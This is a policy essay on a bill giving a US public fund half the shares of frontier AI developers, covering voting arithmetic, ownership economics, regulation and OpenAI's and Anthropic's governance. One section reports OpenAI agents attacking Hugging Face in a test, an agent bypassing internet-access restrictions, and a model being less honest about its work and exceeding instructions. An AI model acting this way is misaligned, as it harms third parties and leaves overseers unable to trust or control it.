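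The bill does not rank the five goals, so the shield would cover directors who delayed a model because it had failed a test, but also those who delayed a safe model to protect jobs or approved one of doubtful safety because the company needed the money. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that government directors would bring perverse incentives into the boardroom. Supporters could reply that private directors have their own strong incentive to release models early, and that at least two of the five goals (public safety and worker welfare) work against it.

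A commission that wanted to deliver the yearly payout would still have a reason to hurry models to market. Sanders told reporters that the payout would come from dividends, according to Roll Call. The shareholders who own the other half would receive the same 5 percent, so Anthropic, worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, would have to pay out $55 billion a year in total. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

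The commission would have to publish its votes at least once a quarter. Few safety decisions would appear there, because directors make them without a shareholder vote. The bill also requires an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of a developer, but another clause bars anyone on a developer's board from being a commissioner, so the report would have nobody to cover. This looks like a drafting error, which Congress could fix by changing one word. Even then, the report would leave out material information that the company had not made public, which would include most of what matters about an unreleased model.

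### The arithmetic of exactly half

In his June article, published before the bill's text, Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board". Board elections don't usually divide seats that way, because shareholders normally vote on each seat separately, so a bloc that can win one seat can win all of them.

Suppose the fund holds 50 votes in 100. If the owners of all the other shares vote against it, the result is a tie. If the owners of only 80 percent of the other shares vote, the fund casts 50 votes out of 90, or 56 percent, and can elect the entire board. More generally, a holder with a fraction $f$ of the votes, when a fraction $t$ of the remaining votes take part, casts this share of the total:

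$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)\,t}$$

If the other shareholders cast 80 percent of their votes, a holder needs a little over 44 percent of all votes to win every seat. Full turnout is rare at a listed company, so the fund would usually win the whole board of a company with a single class of share. Equal representation would require a rule reserving half the seats for each side, which the bill lacks.

A tied shareholder vote would favour the current directors, because Delaware directors stay in office until shareholders elect successors. If the deadlock lasted, a shareholder could ask a court to appoint a custodian, who might then hold the deciding vote over a frontier AI developer.

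The quicker powers, such as removing a director, acting by written consent and amending the charter, normally require a majority of all outstanding shares. Low turnout doesn't reduce that threshold, because shares whose owners never vote still count toward the total. A fund with exactly 50 percent falls one share short. Low turnout could help it win the board election at the next annual meeting, which might be a year away, but it could not dismiss the board the week after a model failed a test.

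The bill leaves two ways around this. Once the fund's directors controlled the board, they could have the company buy back a single share from another investor, which would lift the fund just above half. The fund could also gain an outright majority if a developer underpaid the tax, because the penalty raises the total to 60 percent.

### Founders' shares and the classes that elect directors

The bill's most powerful phrase is "by class of interest". Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds 20 special shares with ten votes each. The founder therefore has 200 of the 300 votes. If the fund received only 100 new ordinary shares, it would have a quarter of the votes and the founder would still have half. Under the bill, the fund would also receive 20 new ten-vote shares, giving it 300 of 600 votes and reducing the founder's share of the vote from two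 thirds to one third.

Anthropic is a harder case. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders' special share, called Class F, keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote however many ordinary shares the company issues. But the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share to the fund, and the two shares cannot each carry 50.1 percent. If they split it evenly, each would carry 25.05 percent. The fund's half of the ordinary shares would add 24.95 percent, giving it exactly 50 percent of the vote.

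Low turnout would help the fund less than it would elsewhere, because the founders would vote. Any four of the seven can decide how their share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the owners of 80 percent of the remaining ordinary shares also voted, the fund would cast 50 of 95 votes, or just under 53 percent, and win the three board seats that shareholders in general elect.

The other four seats belong to Class T. The trust holds the only Class T share, and the bill would create a second one for the fund. With one vote each, neither the trust nor the commission could elect or remove a Class T director without the other's agreement, so the sitting directors would probably stay on. The fund would have three of the seven seats and a veto over changes to the other four. The trust could no longer dismiss the directors it had appointed on its own, so the bill could weaken an existing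 overseer even though it aims to bring safety oversight into the company.

The bill would also change how two other Anthropic provisions work. Employees will receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, and thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Because the fund would also receive half of Class E, they could no longer overrule the trust without the fund's help. KSL reports that the prospectus also requires directors to follow the public benefit provisions even if Class T stock passes to someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission. The bill's shield would free the fund's own directors from the balancing duty on which those provisions rest.

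The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's whole board through its special voting rights. If those rights come with a class of shares, and the fund received half of that class, the deadlock would cover every seat because neither side could fill one alone. The public would own half of OpenAI and might have no directors on its board. So the bill, as drafted, would give the commission the most control over companies with simple share structures, and much less over two of the three developers that Sanders named in his article.

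Congress could avoid this by setting the number of directors the fund appoints, whatever the share classes. Otherwise, a developer with enough warning might escape the fund's control more completely. The bill applies to a corporation's stock, but Delaware lets a charter give votes to bondholders. A founder who held a bond with most of the votes would have control that the tax did not affect, unless Treasury regulations or a court treated the bond as stock.

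### Four sizes of stake

A 5 percent stake, the size Altman floated, would carry about 6 percent of the votes cast if holders of 80 percent of the other shares voted. Its holder could put proposals to the annual meeting, but most such proposals are only requests that the board consider something. Meta, which its founder controls, resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its meetings for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The holder of a passive stake gives up even this limited influence.

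The table compares that stake with a golden share, a stake of exactly half in an ordinary company with a single class of stock, and full ownership.

| Stake | Stopping a release | Ordering more tests or a training pause | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 5 percent | No | No | Does not apply |
| Golden share | Yes, if the charter lists releases | Only by refusing consent to something else | Immediate, once the company asks for consent |
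| Exactly 50 percent | Yes, after winning the board | Yes, after winning the board | Up to a year or so if the existing board resists, then days |
| Full ownership | Yes | Yes | Days |

The holder of a golden share could block a dangerous release sooner than an owner of half the stock could, because the holder would not need to win a board election first. But the veto works only if the people who wrote the charter foresaw that kind of decision. Half the stock would take longer to use, though it would let the owner act through the board on decisions that nobody foresaw. An owner could hold both and rely on the veto until the first election.

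Full ownership removes most of the legal difficulties. The owner has no minority shareholders to protect, does not depend on turnout, and can replace all the directors by signing a document. Delaware law also allows the directors of a wholly owned company to run it for its owner's benefit. But the owner would have to buy all the other shares, which would cost about $1.1 trillion for Anthropic alone at its offering price. The company's researchers could also resign, and an owner that stopped a training run could not prevent the people who designed it from starting a similar one elsewhere.

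## What can ownership reach that regulation cannot, and the reverse?

A regulator can enforce only rules that already exist, while an owner can also decide matters those rules leave open. Suppose the law requires a developer to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. During training, staff notice that the model has become very good at breaking into computer networks, which no rule mentions. The regulator has to write a new rule or interpret an old one more broadly. An owner who already controls the board can have it order more tests that week.

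In economics, a residual control right is the power to decide whatever a contract doesn't settle. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used this idea to work out when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to do it, with prisons as their main example. They also noted that any regulation can be read as an incomplete contract, so the same reasoning can apply to a company that the government only regulates.

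### Cutting costs and improving quality

In their model, a manager runs a facility for the government at a fixed price. He can put effort $e$ into cutting costs, which saves $c(e)$ but lowers the quality of the service by $b(e)$. He can also put effort $i$ into raising quality, which adds $\beta(i)$. All the quantities are sums of money, and each unit of effort costs him 1. The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts or to require the improvements. Society does best when the last unit of each kind of effort brings in exactly what it costs (a prime marks the gain from one more unit):

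$$c'(e)-b'(e)=1,\qquad \beta'(i)=1$$

If the manager owns the facility, he keeps all the savings while the public bears the loss of quality. He earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay more for it, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. He therefore works until

$$c'(e)=1,\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta'(i)=1$$

which means too much cost-cutting and too little improvement.

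If the government owns the facility, the manager needs its consent for both kinds of change, and the two bargain over the gain after subtracting any harm to quality. But the government could replace him and still use part of his idea. He can bargain only over the remaining fraction, $\lambda$, which is 1 if nobody else could carry out the idea and 0 if anybody could:

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,[c'(e)-b'(e)]=1,\qquad \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\beta'(i)=1$$

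He no longer cuts too much, but he now puts too little effort into everything.

Safety testing fits this pattern. Suppose a developer's managers can look for tests to skip, which saves $8\sqrt{e}$ million dollars, and every dollar they save causes 75 cents of expected harm to the public. They can also invent better tests, worth $8\sqrt{i}$ million to the public, and $\lambda$ is one half. The formulas give these results, in millions of dollars:

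| | Saved by skipping tests | Harm from skipping tests | Value of better tests | Cost of effort | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 8 | 6 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Private owner | 32 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Public owner | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.1 | 7.4 |

The private owner skips four times as much testing as society would want, measured by the money saved. The public owner skips very little but gets only half as much value from new tests. Public ownership is better here because the harm is large compared with the saving. If each dollar saved caused only 25 cents of harm, private ownership would be better, by 20 to about 11. The two are equally good when each dollar saved causes about 63 cents of harm.

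Hart and colleagues assumed that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. Frontier AI might break that assumption, since a test that costs a few million dollars could reveal a danger that would cost billions. In their model, a public owner would then refuse every cut, while a private owner would keep skipping tests unless somebody paid it to stop. The model therefore gives a strong reason to prefer public ownership if the worst AI accidents are likely enough to dominate the calculation, but a much weaker one if the main danger is that nobody invents good tests.

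### What the model takes for granted

The government in the model aims for the welfare of everyone in society except the manager, which Hart and colleagues justify by supposing that politics aligns officials' interests with the public's. The public owner in the table skips few tests only because it counts all of the harm. Hart and colleagues also relax the assumption of a well-meaning government in two ways. A corrupt politician privatises too much because he can sell public assets cheaply in return for bribes, while a politician who wants the support of public employees keeps too many services in government hands. Neither case quite covers a government that plays down harm because it shares in the profits, which is the more likely problem with a fund that owns half of an AI company.

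The government is also the only customer in the model. AI developers have millions of customers, many of whom can go elsewhere if a product becomes unreliable. Hart and colleagues show that a private firm has exactly the right incentives if it faces perfect competition and its customers can judge quality for themselves. But competition doesn't protect people who aren't customers. A firm that buys an AI system to write software won't pay less for it just because the same system could help a criminal attack a hospital. The argument for public ownership therefore covers harm to outsiders but not poor product quality.

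Two of their other examples help to sort safety decisions. They preferred private suppliers for weapons because the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation matters a great deal. They preferred public provision for foreign policy because nobody can say in advance what the country will need, and a private contractor could charge for every change in policy. Testing a model for a known danger resembles buying a weapon, because officials can specify a test and a pass mark. Deciding what to do about a behaviour nobody has seen before is closer to foreign policy, so an owner has the advantage over a regulator.

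### The plan to own the atom

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, made a more ambitious argument for ownership. The US State Department had asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could stop countries from secretly building atomic bombs. They concluded unanimously that a treaty enforced by inspectors would fail.

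They thought the underlying trouble was rivalry between nations, which would give each country a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. They also saw practical problems with inspection. Most of the steps towards a bomb are the same as the steps towards a power station, so inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good scientists would not want a job policing other people's work. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind, because they could not look for a design whose principle they had never heard of.

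*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything intrinsically dangerous: the uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material and all research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep safer activities, such as most research and certain power reactors, under the authority's licence. The authority would keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous activities, since new technology might move it.

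Ownership would also make cheating easier to spot. If the authority alone could legally mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the owner meant to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They still considered inspection vital, but it would be much simpler.

Their point about expertise applies well to AI, where a regulator who never trains a model may not know what to look for. The red light doesn't carry over to a fund that only owns shares. If a public body held half of every large American developer, anyone else's training run would still be legal, so discovering one would prove nothing. For the red light to work, the government would also need a law forbidding private companies to train the most dangerous models. The 1946 plan combined ownership with a ban, and much of its effect would have come from the ban.

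The plan failed at the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to lead the negotiations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied that countries should ban atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The United States refused to give up its bombs without controls, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the proposals ten to none on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

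Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The plan's failure shows how hard it is to create an owner with worldwide reach when the countries that matter most are racing each other. It doesn't show whether public ownership would have kept atomic energy safe, because the proposed authority never existed. Congress could take American AI developers into public ownership without foreign consent, but it couldn't do the same to Chinese developers.

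### What rules can do that an owner cannot

Regulation can govern companies that public ownership cannot, such as Meta, whose founder can outvote ordinary shareholders, and developers that do not yet exist. It also stays in force if a later government sells the state's shares.

Rules also come with public reasons. A federal agency in the United States must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its final choice, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is arbitrary. A company can appeal an order it thinks is unlawful. A board that holds back a model owes the public no explanation, and its minutes are private. Customers and rival companies cannot challenge its decision, though minority shareholders may sue. This lack of scrutiny matters because a public owner could hold back a harmless model for bad reasons as easily as it could release a dangerous one.

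Regulation can also impose penalties that ownership cannot. An owner can dismiss a chief executive who hid a test result, but fining the company or imprisoning the executive requires a law. Because the law sets these penalties in advance, managers can take them into account before they act.

Rules depend on somebody enforcing them. Hart and colleagues describe ESMOR, a private company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. Its contract specified what types of workers to hire and how to train them. ESMOR found a way within the terms to hire former warehouse guards, and it broke the terms on training. It also told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials who worked on the site. In June 1995 the detainees rioted and the guards fled. The immigration service had been slow to use its powers. Public ownership would have removed ESMOR's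 reason to save money on guards, but the same slow officials would have run the centre.

### The government's share of the profits

*Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that critics such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compare a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates to a referee with money on the game.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier share the senator's goals but raise a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They argue that a government that profits from AI companies would want to clear away regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, suppress competition and push people to use AI whether or not it suits the task. They point out that if the chip maker Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would also double in value, so its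 managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that this is why AI billionaires are open to the idea. They would rather tax the companies, for example on their data centres' energy use, and have governments build their own AI models. The American Action Forum's *AI* adds that companies could use the government's board seat to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

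Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, saying that its dependence on oil companies has inhibited the government from acting on climate change. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Norwegian state gets most of its oil money from taxes and its direct interests in oil fields, not from the fund's shares. It would still depend on oil if the fund sold every oil share it owns. Norway does support the broader claim that governments protect industries that pay for their budgets. But that claim also counts against the taxes that Sanders and Schneier prefer, because a tax on data centres' energy brings in more money as people use more AI.

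The government already has a stake in every profitable American company through the corporate tax, which the economist Dean Baker, cited by Avi-Yonah, describes as a partnership in which the government takes 21 percent of the profits. If a fund also owned half of a developer, the public's share of each dollar of taxable profit would rise to 21 cents plus half of the remaining 79, or about 60 cents. A 5 percent stake would raise it to about 25 cents, and a golden share with no claim on income would leave it at 21. The conflict of interest is therefore a matter of degree, and it grows quickly with the size of the stake. It also depends on who receives the money, because few voters notice corporate tax receipts, but they would notice the yearly payment in the senator's plan and might resent a regulator who put it at risk.

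Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal lies behind the senator's bill, argue that a fund created by Congress would be more accountable and transparent than Trump's one-off deals, and subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules would stop officials from enriching themselves but would not remove the Treasury's own interest in the share price, which worries Sanders and Schneier. Bearer-Friend and Polcz count that interest as an advantage, since a company could no longer report large profits to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities. Avi-Yonah's golden share answers the objection more directly, because it would give the government a veto but no new income to protect. However, it would also give the government no AI wealth to share out.

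### One release, three owners

An owner's decision depends heavily on which effects it counts. Suppose releasing a model would earn the company 10 and cause expected harm of 20 to the public. Ignoring the benefit to users for now, the release would make society worse off by 10, so it should not go ahead.

A private owner gets the whole gain but usually pays for only part of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Suppose it pays for a fifth. A public fund that owns half the company gets half the gain. It may take all the harm into account, or only a fifth because the rest falls on foreigners, people who never trace their losses to the model, or voters after the next election.

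| Who decides | Gain it counts | Harm it counts | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner | 10 | 4 | +6 | Release |
| Public owner that counts all the harm | 5 | 20 | −15 | Hold back |
| Public owner that counts a fifth of the harm | 5 | 4 | +1 | Release |

The last owner makes the same mistake as the private one, though by a smaller margin. In general, an owner with a share $s$ of the gain $G$, who counts a fraction $k$ of the harm $H$, releases the model when

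$$sG > kH$$

The private owner in the table would release a model that earned 10 if the harm was below 50. The careless public owner would release it only if the harm was below 25, because the other shareholders take half of the gain. If the public owner held the whole company, its limit would also rise to 50. A larger stake therefore gives the fund more control but also more incentive to release a harmful model, unless it has to count the harm in full.

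The careful public owner can also make mistakes, because it ignores the other shareholders' half of the gain. It holds back any model whose harm exceeds 5, including one that would earn 10 and do harm of 7, which is worth releasing. A fund that acted for the whole public would count everyone's gains, including those of users, who often value a model at more than they pay for it. If users gained another 15 from the original release, society would be better off by 5, but a fund that counted only dividends and accidents would block it.

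A regulator can deter the private owner, whose balance is +6, with a fine if the expected penalty exceeds 6 units. If each unit is $100 million and the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion. A fine would work less well on a company that the government half owns, because half the money would come from the other shareholders and the rest would only move from one public account to another.

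### What regulators can do now

The European Union comes closest to penalties of that size. Its AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on sale before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

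The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, a little below Anthropic's pace in 2026, the maximum is $1.2 billion. That is just enough to deter the private owner in the example if the Commission catches half of all violations and imposes the maximum each time. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but the Act gives it no power to stop an American company from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

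The American state laws require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's, New York's and Illinois's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

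New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, wherever the developer has its headquarters, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), these companies must publish a framework that covers how they govern themselves and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must publish its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is in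 imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The maximum fine in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.03 on the scale of the release example. It also applies to failures to publish or report, so a developer that honestly described a serious risk and then released the model anyway could comply with most of these duties. Disclosure may still change what companies do, since customers, insurers and journalists can read what they publish. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of whether a company follows its own framework. None of the three states requires a regulator's approval before a release, whereas a controlling owner or the holder of a well-drafted golden share could make a release wait for its approval.

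The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November to let stricter state laws survive.

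Trahan may find her bill easier to pass because the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

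Speed remains a difficulty for any of these bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed federal law that would override state rules for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If national rules stayed unchanged for that long, many decisions would be left to whoever controlled the companies.

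## What happened when owners with a safety mission held power over AI developers?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a mission-holding owner can choose most of the board. Such an owner is a foundation or trust with legal power over a company and a duty to a stated mission rather than to profit. Neither owner is a public fund, but both have the job a public fund with a controlling stake would have, which is to make a company put safety ahead of income when the two conflict. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent years asking for a similar arrangement and never got one. At Meta, one shareholder can outvote everyone else. There are just four cases, and outsiders see only part of each, but they are the closest evidence there is about AI developers themselves.

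### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and its directors chose their own successors, so investors could neither choose nor dismiss them. The company advised investors in its operating agreement to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The board had more power than a public fund would have with half the votes in an ordinary company.

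The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, almost everyone whose cooperation it needed refused to cooperate. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing, learned of the dismissal only just before the announcement. It offered jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal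 put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned to OpenAI four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The directors had not lost a lawsuit or a vote, and they could have held out and let the staff leave. The New York Times reported that one of them, Helen Toner, told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But the staff would probably have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power.

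The episode is seriously flawed as a test of safety oversight. According to an independent review, the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because they were worried about AI safety. The board had not asked for a delay or more testing, and nobody knows whether 700 people would have threatened to resign over a two-month postponement. Dismissing a popular founder may be the hardest thing a board can attempt, but it is also the sanction that gives force to the board's smaller orders. A chief executive who knows that the board can't carry it out has less reason to obey those orders.

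### What two attorneys general obtained

The dismissal and return led OpenAI to try to restructure itself, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Its initial plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. But OpenAI was a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities' assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

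Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to abandon the plan, and OpenAI instead put its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control. In late October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the deal in court. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company but owns 26 percent of it, less than Microsoft's 27 percent (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025).

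The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum does not describe the removal power as sole, so other shareholders may also have it, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. A government stake of the kind Altman has suggested could therefore include such votes only if the Foundation agreed. Because the Foundation's rights belong to a class of shares, the Sanders bill could deadlock the company's board elections.

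On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the release example, where an owner compares its share of the gain with the harm it counts, this rule sets the owner's share of the gain to zero. But directors could still consider money as a means to the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A director could sincerely argue that the company can only do this if it stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it needs revenue from releases to do so.

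The strongest safety power belongs to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can require the company to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This is a residual control right, like an owner's. Under the memorandum, the committee will also have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training, so the committee's power over a dangerous training run depends on how broadly "effective approval right" is read.

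The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. He attends its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors, including any safety information. How much he can learn from it is unclear, but he at least has no duty to the company's shareholders.

California also kept some powers. The Foundation must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a deal at the Foundation's expense. Executives must be available to meet his office every quarter. None of these powers is a veto, and if the two sides disagreed about the memorandum, a San Francisco court would have to settle the dispute.

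Two state attorneys general reshaped OpenAI's safety governance without buying shares or waiting for a new law. They could do this because OpenAI started as a charity. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not, so no attorney general has the same power over them.

Critics disagree about how much the officials won. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring closely, welcomed the mission-only rule as a "critical foundational requirement". Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". Altman's dismissal is an obvious counterexample if the directors were acting on the nonprofit's values. But it was reversed within a week, which is a good reason to doubt the nonprofit's control even if Weissman is wrong that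 there is no evidence of it.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

Less than a year after OpenAI adopted its new structure, its safety decisions began to cost it money. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, it halted training of its most advanced models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. On 28 September, it cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

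Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding jobs without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, and the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. Anthropic released a competing model the same day. But GPT-6.1 Astra was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

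Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal staff group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides, Stokel-Walker explains. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releases. The two accounts are compatible if management decides first and the committee can overrule it. Rai attributes the decision to cancel the release to OpenAI and the reasons to Jain, and mentions neither the committee nor the Foundation. Management most likely cancelled the release itself. It is not clear who ordered the training pauses.

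The managers had reasons for caution that had little to do with the Foundation. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to bar it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. If OpenAI had released a model it knew to be less honest than the last one and something had gone wrong, its own test results would have been strong evidence against it. A conventional private company might have held the model back for the same reasons. The committee may still have mattered, since managers who expect a veto have less reason to propose a risky release.

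Two weeks before the September pause, the Foundation had added Paul Christiano to the committee. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's.

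The memorandum required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano joined about seven weeks before that deadline. Many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation is supposed to restrain OpenAI, but its charitable plans depend on the company's value. It has pledged $25 billion to health and AI safety, and its 26 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion.

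### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 they designed an owner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that would act less abruptly than OpenAI's board did a few months later. The trust acts only through the directors it elects, and it gained the power to elect them in stages. In December 2023 it chose one director out of five, and a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it would eventually choose three. Anthropic had said earlier that year that the trust would elect a majority within four years. By the time the company listed in November 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven directors.

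Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who discussed the design with Anthropic, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. That stability comes with a longer chain of command. To delay a release, the trustees must persuade directors, who must then instruct the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The directors must also balance the mission against shareholders' interests, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do on safety questions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but NDTV Profit found narrower powers in the prospectus.

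A decision about a dangerous release might not reach the directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board. The board could adopt such a requirement by resolution, but four directors would have to support it.

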